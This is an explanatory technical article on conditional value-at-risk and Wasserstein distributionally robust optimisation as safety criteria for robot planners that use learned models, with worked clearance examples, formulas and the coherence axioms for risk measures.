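# Conditional value-at-risk and Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation as safety criteria for learning-based robot control

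## Why a robot with a learned model needs a risk criterion

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation are two criteria for judging whether a robot's planned motion is safe enough. CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%, and a planner that uses it keeps that average below a limit. Wasserstein robustness accounts for possible errors in the robot's estimate of how likely each outcome is. It requires the plan to be safe under every probability distribution within a set distance of that estimate. CVaR came to robotics from finance, and distributionally robust optimisation came from operations research. Some robot planners now combine them.

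The criteria matter most for robots that plan with models learned from data, because such a model can be badly wrong in situations where nobody has tested it.

### The control loop and its learned parts

Control engineers describe a robot as a loop. At each time step the robot is in some state (its position and speed, say) and applies an action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. A disturbance acts on it as well: a gust, a patch of loose gravel, another vehicle's next move. Together they determine the next state:

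next state = f(state, action, disturbance)

The function f is the dynamics. The robot's model consists of an approximation of f and a probability distribution for the disturbance, and a plan is a sequence of actions whose consequences the robot has computed with that model. A policy, or controller, is a rule that gives an action for each state. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) turn this into a safety problem in *Safe Learning in Robotics* by adding a cost function that encodes the task and constraints that define the safe states and permissible actions.

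A common way to plan in this loop is model predictive control (MPC). The controller finds the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, applies only the first, and then solves again from the robot's new state. Replanning limits how long an error can build up, but it helps little with errors that matter within the next second, such as a wrong guess about which way a cyclist will turn.

Engineers can use data to model almost any part of the control loop. The classic case is the dynamics. When a robot arm picks up a payload of unknown mass, for example, a statistical model has to supply what the known physics leaves out. One popular tool is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. After fitting, it returns a mean and a variance for each new input, and with the usual settings the variance grows with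 distance from the data. A neural network can also return a variance. In *Terminal Matters* (2026), a motion-planning paper, the network learns the robot's motion and the spread around it from the same data, with a training loss that penalises errors in both.

Other methods learn a model of the robot's surroundings rather than its own dynamics. Hakobyan and Yang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Map for Learning-Based Motion Planning and Control*, fit a Gaussian process to an obstacle's recent manoeuvres and forecast its motion 15 time steps ahead. In their example, the predicted path does not follow the real one early on, when there are few observations. With more data, the forecast still misses a bend because the obstacle changes heading suddenly, with no sign of the change in its past motion. The forecast gets close to the true path only after a period without sudden changes.

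Perception also introduces errors. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit et al., 2024) describes a rescue robot that builds its map with computer vision. Because the map is uncertain, engineers might use past experiments to choose a safety margin and shrink the area the robot treats as passable by that amount. But conditions at the disaster site may be very different from those in the experiments, so the robot could waste time on detours if the margin is too wide or get stuck if it is too narrow.

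A robot may also learn the policy itself. A vision-language-action model, for example, maps camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction straight to a short sequence of future actions, with no explicit plan to inspect. One remedy is a safety filter, which checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that may be unsafe. Brunke and colleagues review filters that switch to a known safe backup controller and others that alter the proposed action directly. Both kinds need a risk criterion, a calculation of whether an action may be unsafe.

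### Randomness and ignorance

Researchers divide a robot's uncertainty into two kinds, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes for learned models of an environment. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, which means the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which arises where there is too little training data for reliable predictions. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A single neural network tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so a practical remedy is to train several and use their disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

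The split has an exact form when variance is the measure of uncertainty:

total variance = average of the variances within each model + variance of the models' means

Suppose two models predict the gap that a robot will leave when it passes an obstacle. One gives a mean of 0.4 m and the other 0.8 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The average variance within the models is 0.01 m², which comes from randomness. The variance between their means is 0.04 m², which comes from ignorance. Better data could remove this second part, which is four fifths of the total variance.

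*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same split to learned robot policies. The exact calculation averages over every plausible setting of the model's parameters, which is intractable for large pretrained models. A handful of trained networks can stand in for the full average, but networks that share training data can agree with each other and still be wrong.

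The uncertainty that matters for a risk criterion is uncertainty about the probability distribution itself. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) starts from the fact that we never observe the true distribution, only samples from it. A decision that looks best on one dataset often disappoints on another from the same source, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. This happens because an optimiser choosing among many candidates tends to pick one that the data happen to make look better than it is. A planner that searches thousands of trajectories using a learned forecast faces the same problem.

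The data may also come from different conditions than those the system meets in use, a problem called distribution shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of historical data and data from other environments or sensing conditions. Collecting more data from the old source does not reduce this shift.

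### Four ways to judge one manoeuvre

Suppose a mobile robot is about to pass a moving obstacle. Its predictor returns 20 equally likely values for the clearance, the smallest gap between the robot and the obstacle as they pass. The three lowest values are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 m.

Safety criteria use a loss, a number that grows as an outcome gets worse. For collision avoidance, the loss is the required clearance minus the actual clearance. If the robot only has to avoid contact, the required clearance is zero, so the loss is minus the actual clearance. The three largest losses are then −0.05, −0.15 and −0.30 m, and a positive loss means a collision. Akella and colleagues suggest using the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle, while Hakobyan and Yang square the distance before negating it.

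The loss is random, so a planner that compares two manoeuvres needs to summarise each one's loss as a single number. The simplest choice is the expected value, but many easy passes can hide a rare disaster in the average. The expected loss in the example is below −0.28 m, which looks safe but does not rule out such a disaster. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) question whether a passenger would be satisfied to know that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Engineers can raise the penalty for crashes until minimising the average gives acceptable results, but Majumdar and Pavone consider this "cost function hacking" that can easily produce irrational behaviour.

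At the other extreme, robust control assumes a bounded set of disturbances and designs for the most harmful of them. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) credit this approach with tremendous success in aerospace. They consider it suitable when engineers know the bounds with enough certainty, the bounds do not change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. It is poorly suited to traffic, because bounds wide enough to cover everything a pedestrian could do leave hardly any room to drive. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose only aim was never to crash would stay in the garage.

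A chance constraint falls between the extremes. It limits the probability of a positive loss to 1−α, where the confidence level α is the share of outcomes that counts as ordinary. With α = 0.95, the constraint permits one collision among the 20 forecasts. Chance constraints suit yes-or-no events and may be enough for an application in which all contact is equally bad. However, they do not account for severity, so a scrape counts the same as a head-on impact.

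CVaR also measures severity by averaging the loss over the worst 1−α share of outcomes. Majumdar and Pavone describe it as a measure of "how bad is bad". With α = 0.90, the tail is the two closest passes, and their average loss is −0.10 m.

Here is how the manoeuvre scores on each criterion, first with the forecast as given and then with the obstacle 0.10 m closer than predicted in every case.

| Criterion | Forecast as given | Obstacle 0.10 m closer |
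|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | below −0.28 m | below −0.18 m |
| Worst of the 20 losses | −0.05 m | +0.05 m |
| Probability of collision | 0% | 5% |
| CVaR at α = 0.90 | −0.10 m | 0.00 m |

If the forecast is exact, the plan meets every criterion. A forecast error of 0.10 m, which is small for a predictor that can miss a turn, makes one of the 20 outcomes a collision. The expected loss is still well below zero. CVaR is exactly zero, the limit, because the tail average also includes the second-closest pass, whose 0.05 m clearance cancels the collision. At α = 0.95 the tail would contain only the collision, and the plan would fail.

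So a CVaR limit caps the probability of a collision at 1−α, here 10%, but does not rule collisions out. It also accounts for how large the losses in the tail are. The cap follows because a low CVaR implies a low value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that is exceeded with probability at most 1−α, as Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* points out for financial portfolios.

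All of these numbers are calculated from the 20 forecasts, so they will be wrong if the forecasts are wrong. Even 20 independent draws from the true distribution can miss unlikely outcomes, since an outcome with a probability of 5% has a 36% chance of not appearing in them.

Wasserstein robustness adds protection against errors in the estimated distribution. Engineers centre a ball of radius ε on that distribution, and the robot evaluates its plan under the worst distribution inside the ball. The distance between two distributions is how far probability mass has to move, on average, to turn one into the other. In the example it is measured in metres, and an obstacle that is 0.10 m closer in every case corresponds to a distance of 0.10 m. At radius zero the robot plans with the estimated distribution alone, while a very large radius can make it too cautious to move. Hakobyan and Yang combine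 the two criteria by limiting the worst-case CVaR, which is the largest CVaR under any distribution in the ball.

### From finance and operations research to robots

Risk-sensitive control predates the use of either criterion in robotics. Akella and colleagues trace it to 1972, when Howard and Matheson studied sequential decisions under an exponential utility, which is roughly equivalent to the mean cost plus a penalty on variance. Wang and Chapman report that exponential utility was usually the preferred criterion until the early 2000s, and it is still used.

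CVaR in its modern form dates from about 2000. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to minimise a portfolio's CVaR and find its VaR in the same calculation, often by linear programming, and they noted that the method could be useful outside finance. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

By 2015 several algorithms had applied CVaR to sequential decision-making, and Chow, Tamar and colleagues list them in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). They also show that minimising CVaR is equivalent to minimising the expected cost under the worst errors in the model's probabilities, up to a fixed limit on those errors. This result made CVaR more attractive for robots with imperfect models. Two years later Majumdar and Pavone made the case for CVaR to roboticists, using axioms they adapted from finance.

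Distributionally robust optimisation dates back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must order stock without knowing the distribution of demand, but it stayed a niche subject for decades. The Wasserstein version was particularly hard to solve because the leading methods relied on slow global optimisation that was not guaranteed to find the true worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that many of these problems reduce to convex programs, which standard solvers handle well. Control researchers took up the data-driven approach soon afterwards, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018) is an early example.

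Long and colleagues (2026) cite applications of distributionally robust methods in MPC, path planning and navigation among pedestrians. They compare these methods with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set error margins around a model's predictions. Conformal prediction assumes only exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration and test data carries no information. A distributionally robust guarantee requires an ambiguity set, such as a Wasserstein ball, that contains the true distribution, and building such a set from finite data generally requires further assumptions about that distribution.

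## How conditional value-at-risk is defined and computed

A planner that limits CVaR under many possible distributions must first be able to compute it under one. The definition starts from the value-at-risk. For a random loss L and a confidence level α,

VaR = the smallest number z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ α

CVaR = the average of L over the worst 1−α of the probability

In the example with 20 clearances, the three largest losses were −0.05, −0.15 and −0.30 m. At α = 0.90, 18 of the 20 losses must lie at or below the VaR, so the VaR is −0.30 m. The CVaR is −0.10 m, the average of the two losses above the VaR.

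Many papers instead define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the VaR. The two definitions agree for a continuous distribution but differ here because the VaR is itself one of the 20 outcomes, so the second definition averages three losses and gives −0.17 m. Rockafellar and Uryasev first assumed a continuous distribution for simplicity, then dropped that assumption in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) because models built from samples or scenarios always violate it.

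Their general definition splits the probability of an outcome that straddles the edge of the tail. At α = 0.92 the tail holds 8% of the probability, with all 5% from the closest pass and 3% from the second closest. The CVaR is then (0.05 × −0.05 + 0.03 × −0.15)/0.08, or about −0.09 m, slightly worse than before. CVaR always changes continuously with α, whereas the VaR jumps from −0.30 to −0.15 m as soon as α rises above 0.90.

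### The minimisation formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev found another expression for CVaR that makes it practical to optimise:

CVaR = the minimum over z of z + E[(L − z)+]/(1−α)

Here (L − z)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds z, or zero if it doesn't, and E is the expected value.

In the example, when z = −0.30 m, the two closest passes exceed this threshold by 0.25 and 0.15 m, and the other 18 don't exceed it. The average excess over all 20 outcomes is 0.02 m. Dividing by 0.10 gives 0.20 m, and adding z gives −0.10 m, the same CVaR as before. The result is the same for every z from −0.30 m to −0.15 m, and the VaR is the left end of this interval. Outside the interval the expression is larger. For example, it equals −0.05 m at z = −0.05 m.

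To see why the minimum falls at the VaR, suppose z rises by a millimetre. The first term grows by a millimetre, and the second shrinks by P(L > z)/(1−α) millimetres. Raising z therefore lowers the total while P(L > z) is greater than 1−α, which holds until z reaches the VaR. At the VaR, the total equals the VaR plus the average excess over it within the tail, which is the tail average.

The formula helps when the planner is still choosing a plan, because the planner can search over the plan and z together without sorting the outcomes. Averaging the tail directly requires knowing which outcomes are in it, and these change with the plan. For example, a steering correction that widens the closest pass may make a different forecast the worst one.

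This search is a convex problem if the loss is convex in the plan for every outcome and the set of allowed plans is convex. Every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum, so a standard solver can find the best plan reliably. Under these conditions, (L − z)+ is jointly convex in the plan and z, and averaging over outcomes preserves this. Because of this joint convexity, minimising over z leaves a convex function of the plan.

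A limit on CVaR works the same way, since CVaR is at most zero exactly when some z makes the expression at most zero. With N sampled losses L₁, …, L_N, the planner adds z and one variable uₖ per sample, and requires

uₖ ≥ 0 and uₖ ≥ Lₖ − z for every k

z + (u₁ + … + u_N)/(N(1−α)) ≤ 0

If each Lₖ is linear in the plan, all of these constraints are linear. Twenty forecasts add 21 variables and 41 inequalities, which is a small problem for a modern solver. VaR cannot be reformulated this way, and when it is computed from scenarios, it can have many local minima as a function of the plan.

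In robot control, the loss often violates the convexity condition. The distance to an obstacle is a convex function of the robot's position, so the loss, which is minus that distance, is concave. Paths to the left and right of an obstacle may both be safe while their average goes through it. A planner can restore convexity by keeping the robot on one side of a plane that separates it from the obstacle, but it must then commit to passing the obstacle on one side.

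Rockafellar and Uryasev also assume that the distribution of the uncertain quantities does not depend on the decision. This holds for a gust of wind, but not for a pedestrian who steps back when the robot approaches. In the pedestrian's case, the convexity argument fails even if the loss is convex.

### The Gaussian case

For a Gaussian loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, no minimisation is necessary:

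VaR = μ + σ Φ⁻¹(α)

CVaR = μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/(1−α)

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution function. Both measures amount to a safety margin of a fixed number of standard deviations. The last column below gives the probability of a positive loss when the loss is Gaussian and the plan only just meets the limit, with a CVaR of exactly zero.

| α | VaR margin | CVaR margin | P(L > 0) when CVaR = 0 |
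|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 σ | 1.76 σ | 4.0% |
| 0.95 | 1.64 σ | 2.06 σ | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 2.33 σ | 2.67 σ | 0.4% |

If the loss is Gaussian, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a VaR limit at a higher confidence level, so replacing one with the other affects the plan only through the size of the margin. The two limits differ by more than confidence level only when the shape of the loss's tail varies from plan to plan.

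### What a CVaR limit implies about collisions

A chance constraint requires P(L > 0) ≤ 1−α, which is the same as requiring the VaR to be at most zero (Rockafellar, 2007, *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*).

The minimisation formula gives a direct proof that a CVaR limit implies this constraint, similar to the one in Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of lecture slides. Suppose CVaR ≤ 0. Then some z satisfies

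E[(L − z)+] ≤ −z(1−α)

The left side cannot be negative, so z ≤ 0. If z = 0, the expected positive part of the loss is zero, so a collision has probability zero. If z < 0, every outcome with L > 0 exceeds z by more than −z. The left side is therefore at least −z · P(L > 0), and dividing both sides by −z gives P(L > 0) ≤ 1−α. The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

A plan that satisfies the chance constraint can still fail the CVaR limit. If the closest pass in the example became a 0.25 m overlap between the robot and the obstacle, and the other 19 outcomes stayed the same, the probability of a collision would be 5%, within the 10% that a chance constraint at α = 0.90 permits. But the CVaR would be (0.25 − 0.15)/2 = +0.05 m, so the plan would fail the CVaR limit.

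CVaR is thus a cautious substitute for a chance constraint, and much of its appeal is computational. Chance constraints can be intractable even when the underlying problem is convex, so Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, built a general class of convex, conservative replacements for them. Using CVaR instead of a chance constraint sacrifices some performance. Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, use a 5% tail with Gaussian noise and derive a violation probability of about 2% per time step, in line with the table. This is stricter than necessary if a 5% probability is acceptable. Without the Gaussian assumption, the constraint guarantees only that the probability is at most 5%.

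The other reason to prefer CVaR is that it accounts for how severe a collision is. In the example, doubling the depth of the overlap leaves the collision probability at 5% but raises the CVaR from 0.05 to 0.175 m.

CVaR can only reflect severity that the loss function captures, though. Overlap in metres is a poor proxy for injury, which depends more on speed and mass. With a yes-or-no loss, equal to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, CVaR adds almost nothing to the collision probability p, because it equals p/(1−α), capped at 1. Requiring it to stay below 0.5 at α = 0.90 is equivalent to a chance constraint that keeps p below 5%.

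### Estimating the tail from samples

A planner that has only N samples of the loss, from past data or a learned model, replaces the expected value in the formula with the sample average. The resulting estimate is the average of the largest N(1−α) samples, with the last one weighted fractionally if N(1−α) is not a whole number. It converges to the true CVaR as N grows, which *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* credits to Acerbi and colleagues. With the number of samples a robot can collect, the estimate may still be far from the true CVaR.

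With 10 samples and α = 0.95, the tail should contain half a sample, so the CVaR estimate is the largest of the ten losses. Raising α to 0.99 or 0.999 in order to make the robot more cautious changes neither the estimate nor the robot's plan. There is also a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten samples comes from the worst 5% of outcomes, in which case the estimate is below even the true VaR. For a Gaussian loss, the largest of ten samples is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the true CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations above it.

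The estimate is biased low. For any fixed z, the sampled expression is correct on average, but the estimator uses the z that minimises it for the samples at hand, which pulls the average result below the true minimum. A planner that also chooses its plan to minimise the estimate adds a second downward bias, called the optimizer's curse.

For large N, the typical error follows from treating z as fixed at the VaR, because small errors in z hardly matter near the minimum. The standard error is then approximately

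√[(s² + αm²)/(N(1−α))]

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the excess over the VaR among losses in the tail. The denominator is the expected number of samples in the tail, so 1,000 samples at α = 0.99 provide only about ten that bear on the answer.

The numerator depends on how heavy the tail is. The table compares a Gaussian loss with a heavy-tailed one, whose probability of exceeding a level ℓ is 1/ℓ³ for ℓ ≥ 1. It assumes 1,000 samples and gives all values in standard deviations of the loss, with CVaR measured from the mean.

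| α | Samples in the tail | Gaussian: CVaR | Gaussian: standard error | Heavy tail: CVaR | Heavy tail: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 1.76 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 2.06 | 0.08 | 2.97 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 2.67 | 0.15 | 6.31 | 1.69 |

At α = 0.99 the error is about 5% of the CVaR for the Gaussian loss and 27% for the heavy-tailed one. These figures are rough where only ten samples fall in the tail. Most of the heavy-tailed estimates are too low, and a few that include an extreme sample are far too high.

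If the tail is heavier still, so that the probability of exceeding ℓ falls only as 1/ℓ^1.5, the variance is infinite, the formula above no longer applies, and halving the error takes about eight times as many samples instead of four. If the probability falls as 1/ℓ or more slowly, the CVaR itself is infinite. A clearance loss avoids these extremes because two bodies can overlap only by a limited amount, but contact forces and repair costs have no obvious upper limit.

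If time allows, a robot can make this error small by drawing thousands of samples from its learned forecaster. This gives an accurate estimate of the CVaR of the forecaster's distribution, which may differ from the real one. If the forecaster was trained on 200 recorded encounters, only about ten of them were in the worst 5%, and drawing more samples from the forecaster does not add to that data.

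### Early uses in control

Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, applied the minimisation formula to safety in a control loop. Their loss is the distance from the system's state to a set of safe states, which is zero inside the set. The controller minimises its expected cost while keeping the CVaR of this distance below a tolerance δ at each time step. It uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the final step with z as an extra decision variable at each step. Each step is a convex problem if the safe set and the costs are convex and the next state is an affine function (linear plus a constant) of the current state and action.

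With the signed clearance of the running example, a near miss in the tail can offset a collision. Samuelson and Yang's loss is floored at zero, so nothing can offset a violation, and setting δ = 0 forbids violations altogether, whatever the value of α. A positive δ guarantees only that the state stays within δ of the safe set for all T steps with probability at least α^T, which is 36% for α = 0.95 and T = 20.

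The method was tested on inventory control rather than on a robot. The task was to keep a stock level between 0 and 100 under random demand, represented by 40 samples. At α = 0.90, four of those samples make up the tail. Tightening the limit δ raised the average cost and left fewer starting stock levels from which the controller could meet it. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and even a simple robot arm has a dozen or more.

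A barrier function avoids planning over the whole horizon by checking one step at a time. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, so −h can serve as the loss. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, call h a CVaR barrier function if, for some constant γ between 0 and 1,

CVaR of −h(next state) ≤ −γ h(current state)

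Suppose h is the distance to a wall, the robot is 1 m away and γ = 0.8. The robot's average distance at the next step, taken over the worst 1−α of outcomes, must then be at least 0.8 m. The robot may approach the wall, but more slowly the closer it gets. From any safe state, this required average is at least zero, so the probability of leaving the safe set on the next step is at most 1−α. A safety filter uses the condition as a constraint and picks the permissible action closest to the one the existing controller proposed. Ahmadi and colleagues developed the method for a walking robot, assuming a finite list of possible disturbances with known probabilities.

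The minimisation formula printed in that paper averages the highest values of h, which are the safest outcomes, so anyone implementing the filter should check the sign. Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames gave the formula for the correct tail in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (2022), which also extended the idea to other risk measures. The correction makes the filter easier to compute when the dynamics and h are linear. Ahmadi and colleagues arrived at a non-convex problem in this case and settled for local solutions, but with the correct tail the filter is a convex quadratic program, which a solver can solve to global optimality at every time step.

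## The axioms for risk measures in robotics and what follows from them

CVaR is convenient to optimise, but that doesn't show that it measures danger well, so Majumdar and Pavone looked for a better reason to use it. They listed properties that any sensible rule for turning a random cost into one number should have, then worked out which rules have them all.

### A deposit for every robot

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that decides whether a robot is safe enough to operate. A self-driving car's trip will have random costs from fuel, delays, wear and perhaps a crash. Before the car leaves, the agency asks its owner for a deposit large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover those costs. If L is the random cost, the risk is the size of this deposit, ρ(L), where ρ is a risk measure. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and an extremely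 cautious one would ask for the highest possible cost.

Costs in this story must be measured in money, and Majumdar and Pavone make this a preliminary axiom. Six more axioms describe how a reasonable agency would behave. In these axioms, L and M are the costs of two robots, or of one robot under two controllers.

| Axiom | Condition | What it means for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L ≤ M in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M) | A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain never needs the larger deposit |
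| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for a constant c | A fixed fee of c adds exactly c to the deposit |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bL) = bρ(L) for b ≥ 0 | Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by 100 |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M) | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(L + M) = ρ(L) + ρ(M) if L and M rise and fall together | Two robots that always do badly at the same time earn no discount |
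| Law invariance | If L and M have the same distribution, then ρ(L) = ρ(M) | Only the odds of each cost matter, not which weather causes it |

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed the first four axioms for finance and called a risk measure coherent if it meets them. Subadditivity accounts for diversification by letting the combined risk of two robots be lower than the sum of their separate risks, since one may do well when the other fails. Comonotone additivity requires the combined risk to equal that sum when the robots always fail together.

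Subadditivity applies to the sum of the two robots' separate costs. If the robots share a corridor and can collide, running them together adds a cost that neither has alone, so the agency may ask for more than the sum of the two separate deposits without violating the axiom.

### Worst-case expectations and mixtures of CVaRs

Every coherent risk measure turns out to be a worst case over probability distributions. For each one there is a set P of distributions such that

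ρ(L) = the largest expected cost E_p[L] over all p in P

Any rule of this form is coherent. An expected value meets all four axioms, and taking the largest of several expected values preserves monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity. Subadditivity also holds, because the distribution that is worst for two robots together is no worse for either robot than that robot's own worst distribution. Proving the converse, that every coherent measure has this form, takes some convex analysis. An agency that accepts the four axioms therefore behaves as if it doubted its own probabilities.

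For CVaR, P contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/(1−α) times its original probability. (Rockafellar writes this limit as 1/α, but his definition of α requires 1/(1−α).) In the example from the earlier sections, each of the 20 forecasts has a probability of 0.05. At α = 0.90, no forecast can receive more than 10 times that, or 0.5. The worst distribution in P gives 0.5 to each of the two closest passes, whose losses are −0.05 and −0.15 m, so the CVaR is their average, −0.10 m. At α = 0.95 the factor is 20, and the closest pass can receive all the probability.

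The minimisation formula for CVaR gives a short proof. For any threshold z and any p in the set,

E_p[L] ≤ z + E_p[(L − z)+] ≤ z + E[(L − z)+]/(1−α)

The first inequality holds because the loss is never more than z plus its excess over z, and the second because p multiplies each probability by at most 1/(1−α). Minimising the right-hand side over z gives the CVaR, so no permitted reweighting has an expected loss above the CVaR, and moving all the probability onto the tail gives an expected loss equal to it.

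CVaR therefore protects against a wrong model only in a narrow sense, because reweighting can make a forecast outcome more likely but cannot add one that the forecast leaves out. All 20 clearances are positive, so no reweighting of them produces a collision, but an obstacle 0.10 m closer than forecast does. A Wasserstein ball covers this kind of error because it includes distributions whose outcomes are shifted from the forecast ones.

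Adding comonotone additivity and law invariance narrows the class to weighted averages of CVaRs at different confidence levels, called distortion or spectral risk measures. One example is half the expected cost, which is the CVaR at α = 0, plus half the CVaR at α = 0.95. Equivalently, each measure in the class is a weighted average of the outcomes, sorted from best to worst, with weights that never fall as the outcomes get worse. Two costs that rise and fall together have the same sorted order, so each outcome gets the same weight in both, and the weighted average of their sum equals the sum of their weighted averages.

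Majumdar and Pavone state this theorem for a finite set of outcomes, where it needs an extra condition. Suppose there are two outcomes, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Different costs then always have different distributions, so every risk measure is law invariant. An agency could set its deposit equal to the cost in the likelier outcome, and this rule would meet all six axioms without being a mixture of CVaRs. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, avoid the problem by assuming that no outcome has positive probability on its own. The theorem also holds for equally likely outcomes, such as the 20 forecasts.

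### Two popular criteria that fail

Many robot planners have used the mean cost plus a penalty on its variance. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances, with a weight of 1 on the variance.

| | Costs in the four outcomes | Mean | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Second controller | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 |

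The first controller's cost is never higher than the second's and is sometimes lower, yet a robot that minimises the sum picks the second. It accepts a higher cost in the best case to make its costs less variable, which violates monotonicity. Reducing the weight on the variance to 0.4 makes the robot choose correctly, but it chooses wrongly again if all the costs are ten times as large. Majumdar and Pavone list law invariance as the only axiom that mean-variance meets, but it also meets translation invariance, since adding a constant cost shifts the mean and does not change the variance.

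The robot still picks the worse controller if the standard deviation replaces the variance, with totals of 3.62 and 3.58. For Gaussian losses, a margin in standard deviations avoids this mistake because it coincides with a VaR or CVaR margin. For other distributions, Rockafellar also points out that a convex planning problem may stop being convex once uncertainty is added if the risk measure is not monotone.

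The second counterexample, for VaR, has three outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One plan has costs of 1, 2 and 3 in these outcomes, and the other has costs of 1, 1.99 and 10¹⁰. At α = 0.7 the VaR is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR accepts a 20% chance of catastrophe to lower the VaR by 0.01. The CVaR is about 2.67 for the first plan and 6.7 billion for the second. Raising α above 0.8 would make VaR reflect this catastrophe, but VaR could still miss a rarer one.

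The example is persuasive, though it does not involve subadditivity, the only one of the six axioms that VaR violates. The violation appears with two robots that each have an independent 4% chance of a crash costing $10,000. At α = 0.95, the VaR of each is zero, so the agency asks for no deposit. But the chance of at least one crash is 7.8%, so the VaR of the pair is $10,000. With CVaR, the agency would ask for $8,000 for each robot alone and $10,320 for both.

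### What the axioms leave open

Expected cost and worst-case cost, the two criteria that Majumdar and Pavone began by criticising, both satisfy all six axioms. The axioms exclude some rules that behave oddly, but they do not determine how cautious a robot should be. In the running example with the obstacle 0.10 m closer than predicted, the manoeuvre passes on expected loss and fails on the worst case, so a planner can approve or reject it without violating the axioms. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from how people judge risk in the task at hand, which would make the robot's caution depend on the people studied.

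The axioms also do not determine the loss, and the same CVaR can favour different manoeuvres under different losses. Suppose a planner compares two manoeuvres at α = 0.90, and the tail consists of the two closest passes, which are 0.05 and 0.35 m for the first manoeuvre and 0.22 m both times for the second. If the loss is the negative of the clearance in metres, the planner chooses the second manoeuvre, because its average clearance in the tail is larger (0.22 m against 0.20 m). If the loss is the negative of the squared distance, as in Hakobyan and Yang's planner, the planner chooses the first manoeuvre, which passes within 5 cm, because its average squared distance is larger (0.063 m² against 0.048 m²).

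The deposit argument justifies neither choice, because neither loss is measured in money. Money saved on one robot can pay for another's repairs, but half a metre of spare clearance in one encounter cannot undo a collision in the next. An engineer could put a price on injuries, but the answer would then depend heavily on that price. Even so, work outside finance often draws on finance to support CVaR. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), a reinforcement-learning paper, introduces CVaR by citing banking regulation, which deals with monetary losses.

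Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit low-level control. In their example, a humanoid robot minimises the sum of two penalties, one for leaning away from the vertical and one for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do these tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of the two separate risks would mean. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether to drop or replace both axioms in such cases.

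Two other arguments for CVaR do not depend on the agency. Rockafellar applies coherence to costs of any kind, including safety hazards, and values it largely because it keeps a convex optimisation problem convex and leaves constraints without uncertainty unchanged. Föllmer and Weber cite a theorem that supports CVaR in particular. Among law-invariant convex risk measures that are never below the VaR at level α, the CVaR at level α is the smallest. A risk measure is convex if it satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance and the risk of a weighted average of two costs is never more than the weighted average of their risks. An engineer who wants to replace a chance constraint with a measure of this kind therefore gets the least cautious one by using CVaR. The chance constraint also supplies α, although someone still has to choose the loss.

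### CVaR and the independence axiom

Majumdar and Pavone call their axioms a basis for rational assessments of risk. They leave out independence, which is an axiom of rationality in expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C. CVaR violates this axiom, as a small example at α = 0.5 shows.

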